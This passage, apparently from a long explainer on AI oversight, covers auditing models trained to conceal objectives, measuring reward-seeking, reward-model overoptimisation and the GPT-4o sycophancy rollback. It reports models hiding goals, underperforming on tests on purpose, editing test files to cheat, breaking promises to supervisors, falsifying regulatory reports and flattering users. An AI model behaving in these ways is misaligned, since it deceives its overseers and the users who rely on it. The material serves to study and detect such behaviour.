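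The auditors had several ways around the concealment. One, which the game introduced, was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Training had taught the model not to reveal its objective when answering as the assistant, but it may reveal more when writing as the user.

It is encouraging that three out of four teams succeeded, but a planted secret is easier to find than a real one because the teams knew there was something to find. Auditors did worse in another game, run by Taylor and colleagues, in which they looked for models that deliberately did badly on tests. Questioning the models without seeing inside them was not enough to identify them.

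People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and built 56 models for it to examine. Each started as Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and learned to play a fictitious assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters its users, one favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and one hard-codes the answers to programming tests it can't otherwise pass. Half the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from 40,000 documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, half using only examples of evasive answers and half using penalties for confessing as well.

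The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and one correct guess counted as a success.

| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that writes many openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A helper that has the model write many user messages | 53.2% |
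| A helper that forces the first words of many replies | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, a ready-made auditing program | 30.9% |
| Answers after pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helpers matter more than the techniques. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it succeeded about 35% of the time, no better than with chat alone. The agent never used plain-text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The honesty tool hurt the agent's results because models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent spent its effort on false leads.

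The researchers' method of training a model mattered as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all the tools, the agent found 51.3% of behaviours in models trained on documents and examples of evasive answers, but only 22.2% in models trained on conversations and penalised for confessing. On these models, which were the hardest to audit, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer with something to hide has no reason to choose training that makes its model easier to audit, so the lower figure seems a better guide to how an audit of that model would go.

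Access to the model's internals was of limited help. On the easiest models, tools that read or alter activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models penalised for confessing, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. One such tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks activations down into features people can interpret. It helped the agent discover a model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone. On the model that hard-coded test answers, the same tool revealed features for the input format of competitive programming problems, but agents didn't think of the right hypothesis from this clue and kept asking generic questions about puzzles.

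Even a correct guess in AuditBench identifies a behaviour, not a reward. The flattering models learned by imitating examples or descriptions, not through reinforcement learning that rewarded flattery. In a commercial model, flattery could come from a developer's deliberate choice, from judges who liked being flattered, or from the base model. An auditor needs evidence about the training to tell these causes apart.

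### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An auditor who has the model from before fine-tuning can look for what changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions of a model on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. They averaged the differences between the two versions' activations for the first five tokens, and these averages revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes, the differences translated into words such as "culinary". When they added the differences to the model's activations while it answered unrelated requests, it produced recipes.

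They tried this on 33 models that they or other researchers had fine-tuned for narrow purposes. An agent based on GPT-5 received the differences and could ask the two versions five questions. It identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent without the differences did so for 39%, even with fifty questions. For details of what a model had learned, the relative gap was wider, at 30% against 1%.

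These results depend on how narrow the fine-tuning was. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by becoming slightly biased towards cakes in all contexts, and the method detects that constant bias. When the researchers mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of web text, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded the mark for naming the broad topic. The broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. The method could therefore help an auditor detect a narrow addition to a model, and it worked even when the researchers compared the fine-tuned assistants with base models from before any chat training. But an auditor would probably learn little from it about the reward used to train a general assistant. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models, which were also narrowly fine-tuned, may be unrealistically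 easy to audit for the same reason.

A crosscoder compares two versions of a model more systematically. It joins their activations and learns a shared set of features to reconstruct them (*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, 2026). Features that only the fine-tuned version uses may show what training added. The same paper suggests that this approach may be a poor way to find backdoors because it captures the change only indirectly. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) likewise finds that existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to detect the subtle changes that narrow fine-tuning makes.

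It's also unclear how much looking at a model's internals helps. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared a sparse-autoencoder method with a language model that describes behavioural differences in plain words, and the two performed about equally well. For now, an outsider who can question both versions of a model may not be at a great disadvantage in this kind of comparison without access to activations.

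### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Reinforcement learning might teach a model to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it expects its grader to reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, nobody can tell these apart by watching the model. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, call the second tendency *reward-seeking*. They measure it by changing a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards and seeing whether its behaviour changes too.

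Putting the false claim in the prompt doesn't work reliably, because models can suspect that they are being tested. GPT-5.5 did so when a prompt said that the grader and the user wanted different things, and it did what the user wanted. The researchers therefore fine-tune the model on invented news articles, memos and papers that take the false claim for granted. These documents describe only what the grader and others prefer, never how an AI model behaves, so the model has no behaviour to imitate.

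Suppose the claim concerns two ways of building a list in the programming language Python, a one-line "comprehension" and a longer loop. The measurement has three steps:

1. Fine-tune one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops.
2. Fine-tune another copy on documents in which the grader rewards loops and users prefer comprehensions.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each writes comprehensions.

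With f for comprehensions, ¬f for loops, G for the grader and D for the opposing party, the grader gap is

rate of f given (G wants f, D wants ¬f) − rate of f given (G wants ¬f, D wants f)

If the first copy writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that sides with users has a negative gap.

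The experiments include an opposing party because a model may draw conclusions about one party from what it learns about another. In early experiments without an opposing party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model might follow the grader only because it infers that users want the same thing.

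The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They tested three points of coding style and four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law). Testing each style point with all six pairings of the parties, in both directions, took 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader rose from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever party it was paired with. Gaps between the other parties changed little, which makes it less likely that the rise occurred only because later checkpoints absorbed the documents better. The rise was clear on short Python problems, but smaller and less certain on some other tasks, including longer programming exercises.

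The team also tested promise-breaking, a more serious matter than style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, while the other learned that the grader rewards honesty and that the leadership wants the task finished.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
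|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The last column is the difference in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The researchers use this measure elsewhere because a rate already close to 0% or 100% can't move much further. The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one.

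Before it read any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. Learning that the grader rewards finishing the task therefore changed its behavior little, while learning that the grader rewards honesty changed it a lot. This is what we would expect if the model had already assumed that finishing was rewarded. A second test, in which the model could gain an advantage by falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same widening gap.

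### Does the grader gap measure what it should?

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, a public OpenAI model, to please users, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and the original model's existing preference for the grader. A method biased towards the grader would produce the same error, but this version favoured the grader less than the original model did, which supports their explanation.

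Two models that the team had not trained provide better evidence. Redwood Research had used reinforcement learning on coding tasks to produce models that cheat by editing the test files. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap on comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original to 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood already had the impression that the Kimi model had learned to cheat less thoroughly, so the measurement agrees with an independent judgement. Still, these are only two models, and cheating is not the same as reward-seeking. The team's blog post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), points out that a model can cheat out of habit, for example by always skipping difficult tests, regardless of what the grader rewards.

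The most serious practical weakness is that a small gap is hard to interpret. The team had to revise its documents and training recipe many times before the measurement worked. Another model that showed no gap might not be reward-seeking, or it might have failed to recall the documents while it worked. More capable models may also detect that someone has altered their beliefs. An auditor could therefore put more weight on a large gap than on a small one.

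There are also reasons to doubt how far the o3 result extends. It comes from one training run, mostly on short tasks, and safety training might have strengthened the developer's side. Some of the planted beliefs are odd. A model could reasonably find it easier to believe that a grader checks quotation marks than that a company's leaders have a strict policy on them. Such differences between the documents could inflate a gap, although they are less likely to explain why it grows from one checkpoint to the next. Fine-tuning may also have changed the models in other ways, and the team did not broadly compare their unrelated behaviour before and after. Outsiders can repeat the work on gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, but they don't have the o3 checkpoints.

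An auditor also can't infer the reward from the gap, which measures how far a model follows what it believes the grader rewards. A model with a large gap and a well-designed grader could behave very well as long as its beliefs about the grader stayed the same.

### Why the reward doesn't settle what the model learned

The reverse inference, from a known reward to the learned objective, can also fail. Højmark and colleagues cite an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. An inspector could have read the reward code, logged every input and replayed the run exactly without finding anything wrong. Running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward in every episode, so the reward could not determine which one the agent learned.

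The instructions that accompany a reward can also change what a model learns from it. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found that models rewarded for cheating on their tasks began to misbehave in other situations. The same reward caused less of this wider misbehaviour when the training instructions told the model that such cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. According to Højmark and colleagues, this works by narrowing the difference between what the developers seem to want and what they reward. A model rewarded for cheating with permission may therefore be less likely to learn to break rules in general.

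An overseer who compared only the reward code of two such runs would find no difference. The prompts are also part of the training signal, and here a short instruction changed what the model carried over to other situations. But inoculation is only a partial remedy. *Conditional Misalignment* (Dubiński et al., 2026) reports that common interventions can hide the problem until a particular context triggers it.

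Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, make a more general case against assuming that a trained model satisfies the objective it was trained on, which they call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. They start from a standard result in learning theory. Let L be the loss on the real situations the model will face. The difference between the trained model's loss and the lowest possible loss is the sum of three errors:

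- *Approximation error*: the best parameters for this network still do worse than an ideal system of unlimited size.
- *Estimation error*: the parameters that score best on the training data are not the ones that do best in the real world.
- *Optimisation error*: training stops before it finds the parameters that score best on the training data.

Suppose an ideal coding system would fail on 1% of real bugs, and the best possible parameters for the company's network would fail on 2%. The parameters that score best on the training tasks fail on 5%, and the ones that training finds fail on 6%. The three errors are the differences between successive rates: 1, 3 and 1 percentage points, which add up to the 5-point gap between the agent and the ideal system. Maier and colleagues argue that all three errors are above zero in practice, so no real model fully satisfies its objective, however well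 the developer specified it.

They also state that none of the errors can be negative, but optimisation error can be. If training stops early, the resulting model may fail on only 4% of real bugs, because it has had less time to pick up quirks of the training tasks. The optimisation error is then −1. This hardly affects the conclusion, because the total still can't fall below zero, and it would be zero only if stopping early happened to cancel the other two errors exactly.

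The argument is limited as evidence about a model's goals, because a loss above the minimum shows that the model is imperfect without showing that it is pursuing something else. An agent that fails on 6% of bugs may be trying to write working code but not be good enough to fix them all. The more worrying cases come from estimation error, when two things occur together in the training data and the model learns the wrong one. Maier and colleagues mention an image classifier that learned to associate insects with foliage, and so could fail on an insect photographed against an unusual background. They add that far more rules fit any finite set of training examples than would work well everywhere, so a larger dataset reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

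Someone who knows the reward can design better tests. These would use situations in which the likely objectives lead to different behaviour, such as a level with the coin on the left or a bug-fixing task where the agent can read the tests. But a reward-seeking model that recognises such a situation as a test may do what it predicts the examiner wants, and a good result would then show little about how it behaves when it doesn't expect to be graded.

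## When an indirect measure can stand in for the real aim

An overseer who knows exactly what a training run rewarded still has to find out whether the reward tracks what people want. The coding agent is meant to write software that keeps working, but most of its reward comes from hidden tests. Medical researchers have long faced the same problem. A drug trial may need years to show whether patients live longer, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure, as a surrogate for survival. Statisticians have worked out the conditions under which a surrogate is safe to use, and these also help explain why a measure that describes a system well can be a bad target for training it.

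### Conditions for a valid surrogate

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice defined a valid surrogate as one for which a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the real outcome. His main criterion is that the treatment tells us nothing more about the outcome once we know the surrogate. With Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the real outcome, this is

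P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

As a separate condition, the surrogate has to help predict the outcome.

Let the surrogate be passing the hidden tests, the outcome be whether the bug is still fixed three months later, and the treatment be a new round of training. Here are some invented figures:

| | Passes the tests | Still fixed, if it passed | Still fixed, if it failed | Still fixed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
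| Old agent | 50% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| New agent, criterion holds | 70% | 90% | 10% | 66% |
| New agent fakes some repairs | 70% | 60% | 10% | 45% |

In the bottom row, a change that passes the tests is still six times as likely to last as one that fails, but the pass rate has risen by 20 points and the share of lasting repairs has fallen by 5. A strong correlation between surrogate and outcome is therefore not enough to show that one can stand in for the other. The criterion can also fail when the agent isn't gaming the tests, for example if the new agent passes them on harder bugs whose repairs are more fragile. The overseer can only detect either kind of failure by measuring the real outcome under the new training.

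The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which American researchers began in the late 1980s, is the standard example of a surrogate that failed. Heart-attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed those heartbeats. The researchers first gave the drugs to patients. For the main comparison, they randomly assigned only those whose heartbeats had become more regular to a drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the matching placebos. The drugs more than doubled the death rate, even though the surrogate had improved in every patient in the comparison. The drugs apparently could also trigger fatal rhythm disturbances, which the count of irregular beats did not capture.

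A single surrogate is likely to miss some of the ways in which a treatment works. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang therefore proposed combining several in *The Surrogate Index* (2019). They use a dataset that contains both the short-term measures and the long-term outcome to predict the outcome from the measures. They then apply that prediction to people in an experiment that has only short-term results, and the difference between the treated and untreated groups' average predictions is the estimated long-term effect. It is correct under three assumptions:

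- Nothing else that affects the outcome differs systematically between the treated and untreated groups, as in a randomised experiment.
- The treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term measures, which is Prentice's criterion applied to the whole set.
- The short-term measures predict the outcome in the same way in both datasets.

They tested the method on a job-training programme in California that had nine years of results. Using only employment rates from the first six quarters, they accurately estimated the programme's effect on average employment over the nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those of the direct estimate. The errors were smaller because the prediction excludes later ups and downs in employment unrelated to the early results.

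A developer could build such an index for the coding agent from test results, reviewers' comments and early crash reports, and use it to compare two finished agents. Training on the index is riskier. The developer would have used the old agent's work to estimate the relation between early measures and lasting repairs. Training rewards the new agent for any change that raises the index, including changes that break this relation. Job trainees had no comparable incentive to appear employed for six quarters.

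### Choosing the best of 1,000

Optimisation causes problems even if the measure has no systematic flaw. Suppose a developer generates 1,000 candidate responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the response's true value plus a measurement error. Value and error are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

If the developer could measure value directly, the best of 1,000 candidates would have an expected value of 3.24. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the expected top score is 3.24 × √2, or about 4.58. Value and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average half of the top score is error, and the winner's expected true value is about 2.29. A developer who could measure value directly would need only about 56 candidates to do as well.

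Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When value V and error X are independent and normal with means of zero, the expected value of a candidate with score u is

E[V | score = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

The gain from selecting on the score then equals the gain from selecting on value multiplied by the correlation between score and value, which is 0.71 here. If the correlation were 0.9, the winner's expected value would be 2.92, and if it were 0.3, it would be 0.97.

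This is a mild form of Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart described in 1975 in connection with monetary policy. The law is usually phrased as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant call the mild form regressional Goodhart in a widely used classification. The developer gets only half the value that the score indicated, but selecting harder still helps. With a million candidates, the winner's expected value rises to 3.44. The true value falls as the score rises only if something else also goes wrong.

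### When rare errors are enormous

An indirect measure can fail because of how its errors are distributed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Earthquake damage and personal wealth are roughly heavy-tailed, while people's heights are not. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then the expected true value of responses scoring above a threshold falls back to the average for all responses as the threshold rises.

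The example of the 1,000 candidates shows why. If the values are still normally distributed, but the probability that an error exceeds x is 1/x² for any x above 1, the largest of the 1,000 errors is typically around 30 and the second largest is usually several points lower. Values rarely differ by more than a few points, so the top-scoring candidate is nearly always the one with the largest error, and its value is close to average.

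| Expected true value of the winner | 1,000 candidates | 1,000,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Value measured directly | 3.24 | 4.86 |
| Normal error | 2.29 | 3.44 |
| Heavy-tailed error | about 0.08 | about 0.003 |

With the heavy-tailed error, searching a thousand times harder wipes out what little gain there was.

Developers commonly try to limit such damage by penalising the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point. This is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability after training to its probability before, averaged over the trained model's responses. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can also fail when the error has a heavy tail. With the same error, suppose the trained model behaves as before except that it gives responses with errors above 1,000 in 1% of cases instead of one in a million. Such errors average 2,000, so the average reward rises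 by about 20, while the KL divergence is only about 0.08. If the model instead gives responses with errors above a million in one case in 100,000, the reward rises by the same 20 and the divergence drops to about 0.00015. In both cases almost every response is as good or bad as before training.

This shows that such a model exists, but not that training would find it. Kwa and colleagues expect that, under an ordinary penalty, reward and divergence would more likely grow together, and the true value might grow too. They are more worried about a fixed cap on the divergence. They argue that once the reward is large, a model can raise it with less divergence by making its rare exploits more extreme and letting the quality of its ordinary outputs fall than by maintaining that quality.

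They also looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens with each model, and 16,000 chatbot-written texts with the larger one. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except for the larger model's scores on random strings, which were ambiguous. A targeted search found high-scoring text, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02 at a divergence of more than 13. These results are reassuring for the two models, but they don't cover rewards from other sources, such as profits or view counts, which may well have heavier tails.

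When the error has light tails and is independent of the value, relaxing the penalty can raise the true value without limit. But Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably aren't independent of value. For example, a response that flatters the user may score higher because it leaves out an unwelcome truth, in which case the error rises as the value falls.

The coding agent's reward can't be heavy-tailed, because it never exceeds 1. A limit like this prevents a single extreme score from dominating training, but a fake repair that passes the tests still gets the same reward as a real one.

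### How Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how far a reward model can be optimised against before performance on the real objective declines. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of these labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and tracked the gold model's scores for the results.

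They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks one. The other method was reinforcement learning. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they found that the gold score followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β × ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. In both formulas the gold score rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to zero when d is 5. The divergence for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the score peaks at about 1,400 samples and returns to zero at about 200 billion. Nobody samples that many responses, but reinforcement learning moves a model much further from its starting point for the same improvement.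 For this reason, Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods.

The researchers chose the formulas by trial and error, which would normally be a reason for caution, but they settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and it still fitted when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more data gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but training on the same data four times did not. A penalty on KL divergence worked like stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, although the researchers suspected that this result depended on their settings.

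Gao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to the mild, regressional effect from the selection example. They attribute the decline mainly to what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes the model towards responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped being useful.

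The experiment measures the difference between a proxy and the gold model, but not the difference between the gold model and what people want. The paper acknowledges this large gap. If the proxy and the gold model share a mistake, the gold score can keep rising while the real result gets worse.

Later work has mostly confirmed the shape of these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied newer methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. It found that the reinforcement-learning formula also describes these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. However, a quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well, so the evidence for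 a peak is stronger than the evidence for one exact formula. Removing the effect of response length from the training objective didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

The main revision concerns data. Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a model much like the selection example, in which the true rewards are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. If a developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most K, the expected gain can't exceed

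σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The example of the 1,000 candidates obeys this limit. Its divergence is 5.91, so with σ = 1 and plenty of data the gain is at most 3.44, and direct selection achieves 3.24.

The limit implies that preference data has steeply diminishing returns. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data only from 3.77 to 5.16. Developers can also use the limit as a rough guide to how far to optimise. The allowed divergence should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, because optimising beyond that point can't gain anything more.

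To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each could reach by picking from up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. But a curve in ln M explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than √(ln M) when the researchers added noise to the labels. The two curves were easier to tell apart with larger proxies, but the difference was clear only with noiseless labels. The experiments are therefore convincing evidence that the gains from data flatten out, but weaker evidence that they follow √(ln M).

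The theory from Aouad and colleagues assumes a proxy that makes the best possible use of the data. With such a proxy, optimising too far brings no benefit but does no harm. Real proxies use the data less well, so the earlier account of why the gold score falls still applies. Like Gao and colleagues, they used an AI model in place of people. They also did not run full reinforcement learning.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

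In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, then withdrew it because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained and tested the update.

OpenAI trains its chat models with a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This made sense because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believes its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

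Adding a reward can have this effect even if the existing graders don't change. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.2 lower than a frank one, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.3 higher. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.10. If the weights are equal, flattery raises it by 0.05. Flattery raises the reward whenever the thumbs signal has more than 40% of the weight. These figures are invented, because OpenAI's account doesn't include the real weights.

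OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small share of users who received the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers who tried the model thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage sycophancy, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. The company had to choose between the good test results and the testers' unease, and it released the update.

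The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a weak check because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, the signal that had caused the trouble. OpenAI also uses side-by-side preferences and usage to measure such tests. If training has taught a model to earn thumbs-up by flattering people, its thumbs ratings will be higher in the trial as well, and nobody can tell from the ratings that flattery was the reason. The testers' impressions were vague and subjective, but they did not have this bias, so they deserved more weight than their lack of precision suggested. OpenAI now says that it should have paid closer attention to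 them, and that it will block launches based on such judgements even when A/B tests look good.

There is still some doubt about the cause, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including changes to how the model used its memory of past conversations, and the company doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem more generally to too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with flattery that people come to regret, but satisfaction is also a proxy, and some people may stay satisfied with advice that harms them.

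### Are proxies bad in general?

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that we should expect failures like this from optimising a simplified measure for long enough. He uses a mathematical model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020. The state of the world consists of several features, such as happiness and beauty, and the proxy leaves some of them out. Resources are limited, and increasing any feature uses more of them. If an optimiser raises the proxy as far as it can go, every feature missing from the proxy falls to its lowest possible level. Otherwise the optimiser could raise the proxy further by moving resources from a missing feature to one that the proxy includes.

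In Neth's example, the true value is x + y, the cost limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, neither feature can fall below zero, and the proxy counts only x. The optimiser starts at x = 3 and y = 3, where the true value is 6. It can first use spare resources to raise x to about 3.58 without changing y, which raises the true value to 6.58. After that, it can raise x only by lowering y. It stops when y is 0 and x is about 4.25, so the true value falls to 4.25. The highest possible true value is 6.64, with both features at about 3.32.

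Neth is not satisfied with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's explanation of when optimising a proxy does harm. Their condition guarantees harm only if the neglected features can fall far enough. For example, if x and y both start at 2, the optimiser raises the total from 4 to 4.25, because y can't go below zero. The condition also excludes any case where there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth replaces it with Actual Balance, which holds when some neglected feature is currently above its minimum and any state in which it falls to that minimum is worse than the present one. In that case, optimising the proxy far enough leaves us worse off than doing nothing.

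That seems a reasonable description of an assistant like GPT-4o before the update. It was at least somewhat frank, and an assistant with no frankness would have been worse, however pleasant it was. But the theorem describes how the process ends, without estimating how soon the decline begins. In the example, pursuing the proxy helps until the spare resources run out.

The practical reply to Neth is that a correlated proxy is often good enough when optimisation is limited. In the selection example, an error as large as the value itself reduced the possible gain by only 29%. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, moderate optimisation raised the gold score with every proxy that had learned much from its data. Neth largely accepts this, writing that proxies might be acceptable if people don't optimise them too hard. He also calculates how much a better measure is worth by subtracting the true value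 of the state that the proxy leads to from the true value of the best possible state. In his example the difference is 6.64 − 4.25, or 2.39, so it would be worth paying up to that much to measure and maximise the true value instead. For a developer who can stop early, at a true value of 6.58, the loss is only about 0.06, and an expensive measurement is hardly worth it.

Whether a proxy can stand in for the real aim therefore depends largely on whether anyone can tell when to stop optimising it. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate in advance the point where the proxy fails, because nobody can describe mathematically how it differs from what the developer wants. They conclude that general-purpose AI systems need a firm limit on optimisation. Gao and colleagues' successful prediction suggests that this argument is too pessimistic for settings like theirs, where a developer can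 measure the target itself over part of the range and extrapolate. The argument is much more plausible for aims that nobody measures. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may no longer hold once models are capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

Neth's most plausible remedy is to stop when things get worse, but this assumes that someone notices. OpenAI noticed its model's flattery within days because flattery is easy to see in a conversation. In CAST, a doctor looking at one patient's heartbeat could not see the harm, and only a count of deaths in both groups revealed it. A proxy's effects may also be slow to appear, or other events may hide them.

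Using several measures helps if they fail in different ways. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* recommends this for AI oversight, along with regular checks that each measure still tracks the outcome it stands for, and an expiry date for any measure that nobody has revalidated. The essay also claims that benchmarks feed directly into the reward a model optimises. That is true only if developers train on benchmarks or use the scores to choose between versions of a model, and they can decide to do neither. A company could keep a few measures out of both training and release decisions and use them only to check the others. For the coding agent, it could follow a random sample of changes for three months after each round of training and compare how many bugs stayed fixed with how many the test results had predicted. The comparison would come too late to reward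 those changes, but in time to correct the tests before the next round.

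## Near and remote objectives in training

A developer who wants to reward the coding agent for repairs that last three months could wait three months before giving each reward, or could ask an expert on the day of the change whether the repair looks likely to last. Both rewards concern the same remote outcome, but someone inspecting the training set-up would see a three-month delay in the first case and only a short episode with a reward at the end in the second.

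### What the settings reveal

Four features of a training run limit how far into the future its rewards can reach: how long an episode lasts, how much the algorithm discounts later rewards, when the graders compute the reward, and what evidence they have by then. An overseer with access to the run can observe all four directly.

With a discount factor γ, which multiplies a reward by γ for each step of delay, an agent that received a reward of 1 at every step forever would have a total of

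1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

This total is known as the effective horizon. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 1,000 steps for γ = 0.999.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Weight of a reward 10 steps later | 100 steps later | 1,000 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 step | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.35 | 0.00003 | almost 0 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 1 | the whole episode | 1 | 1 | 1 |

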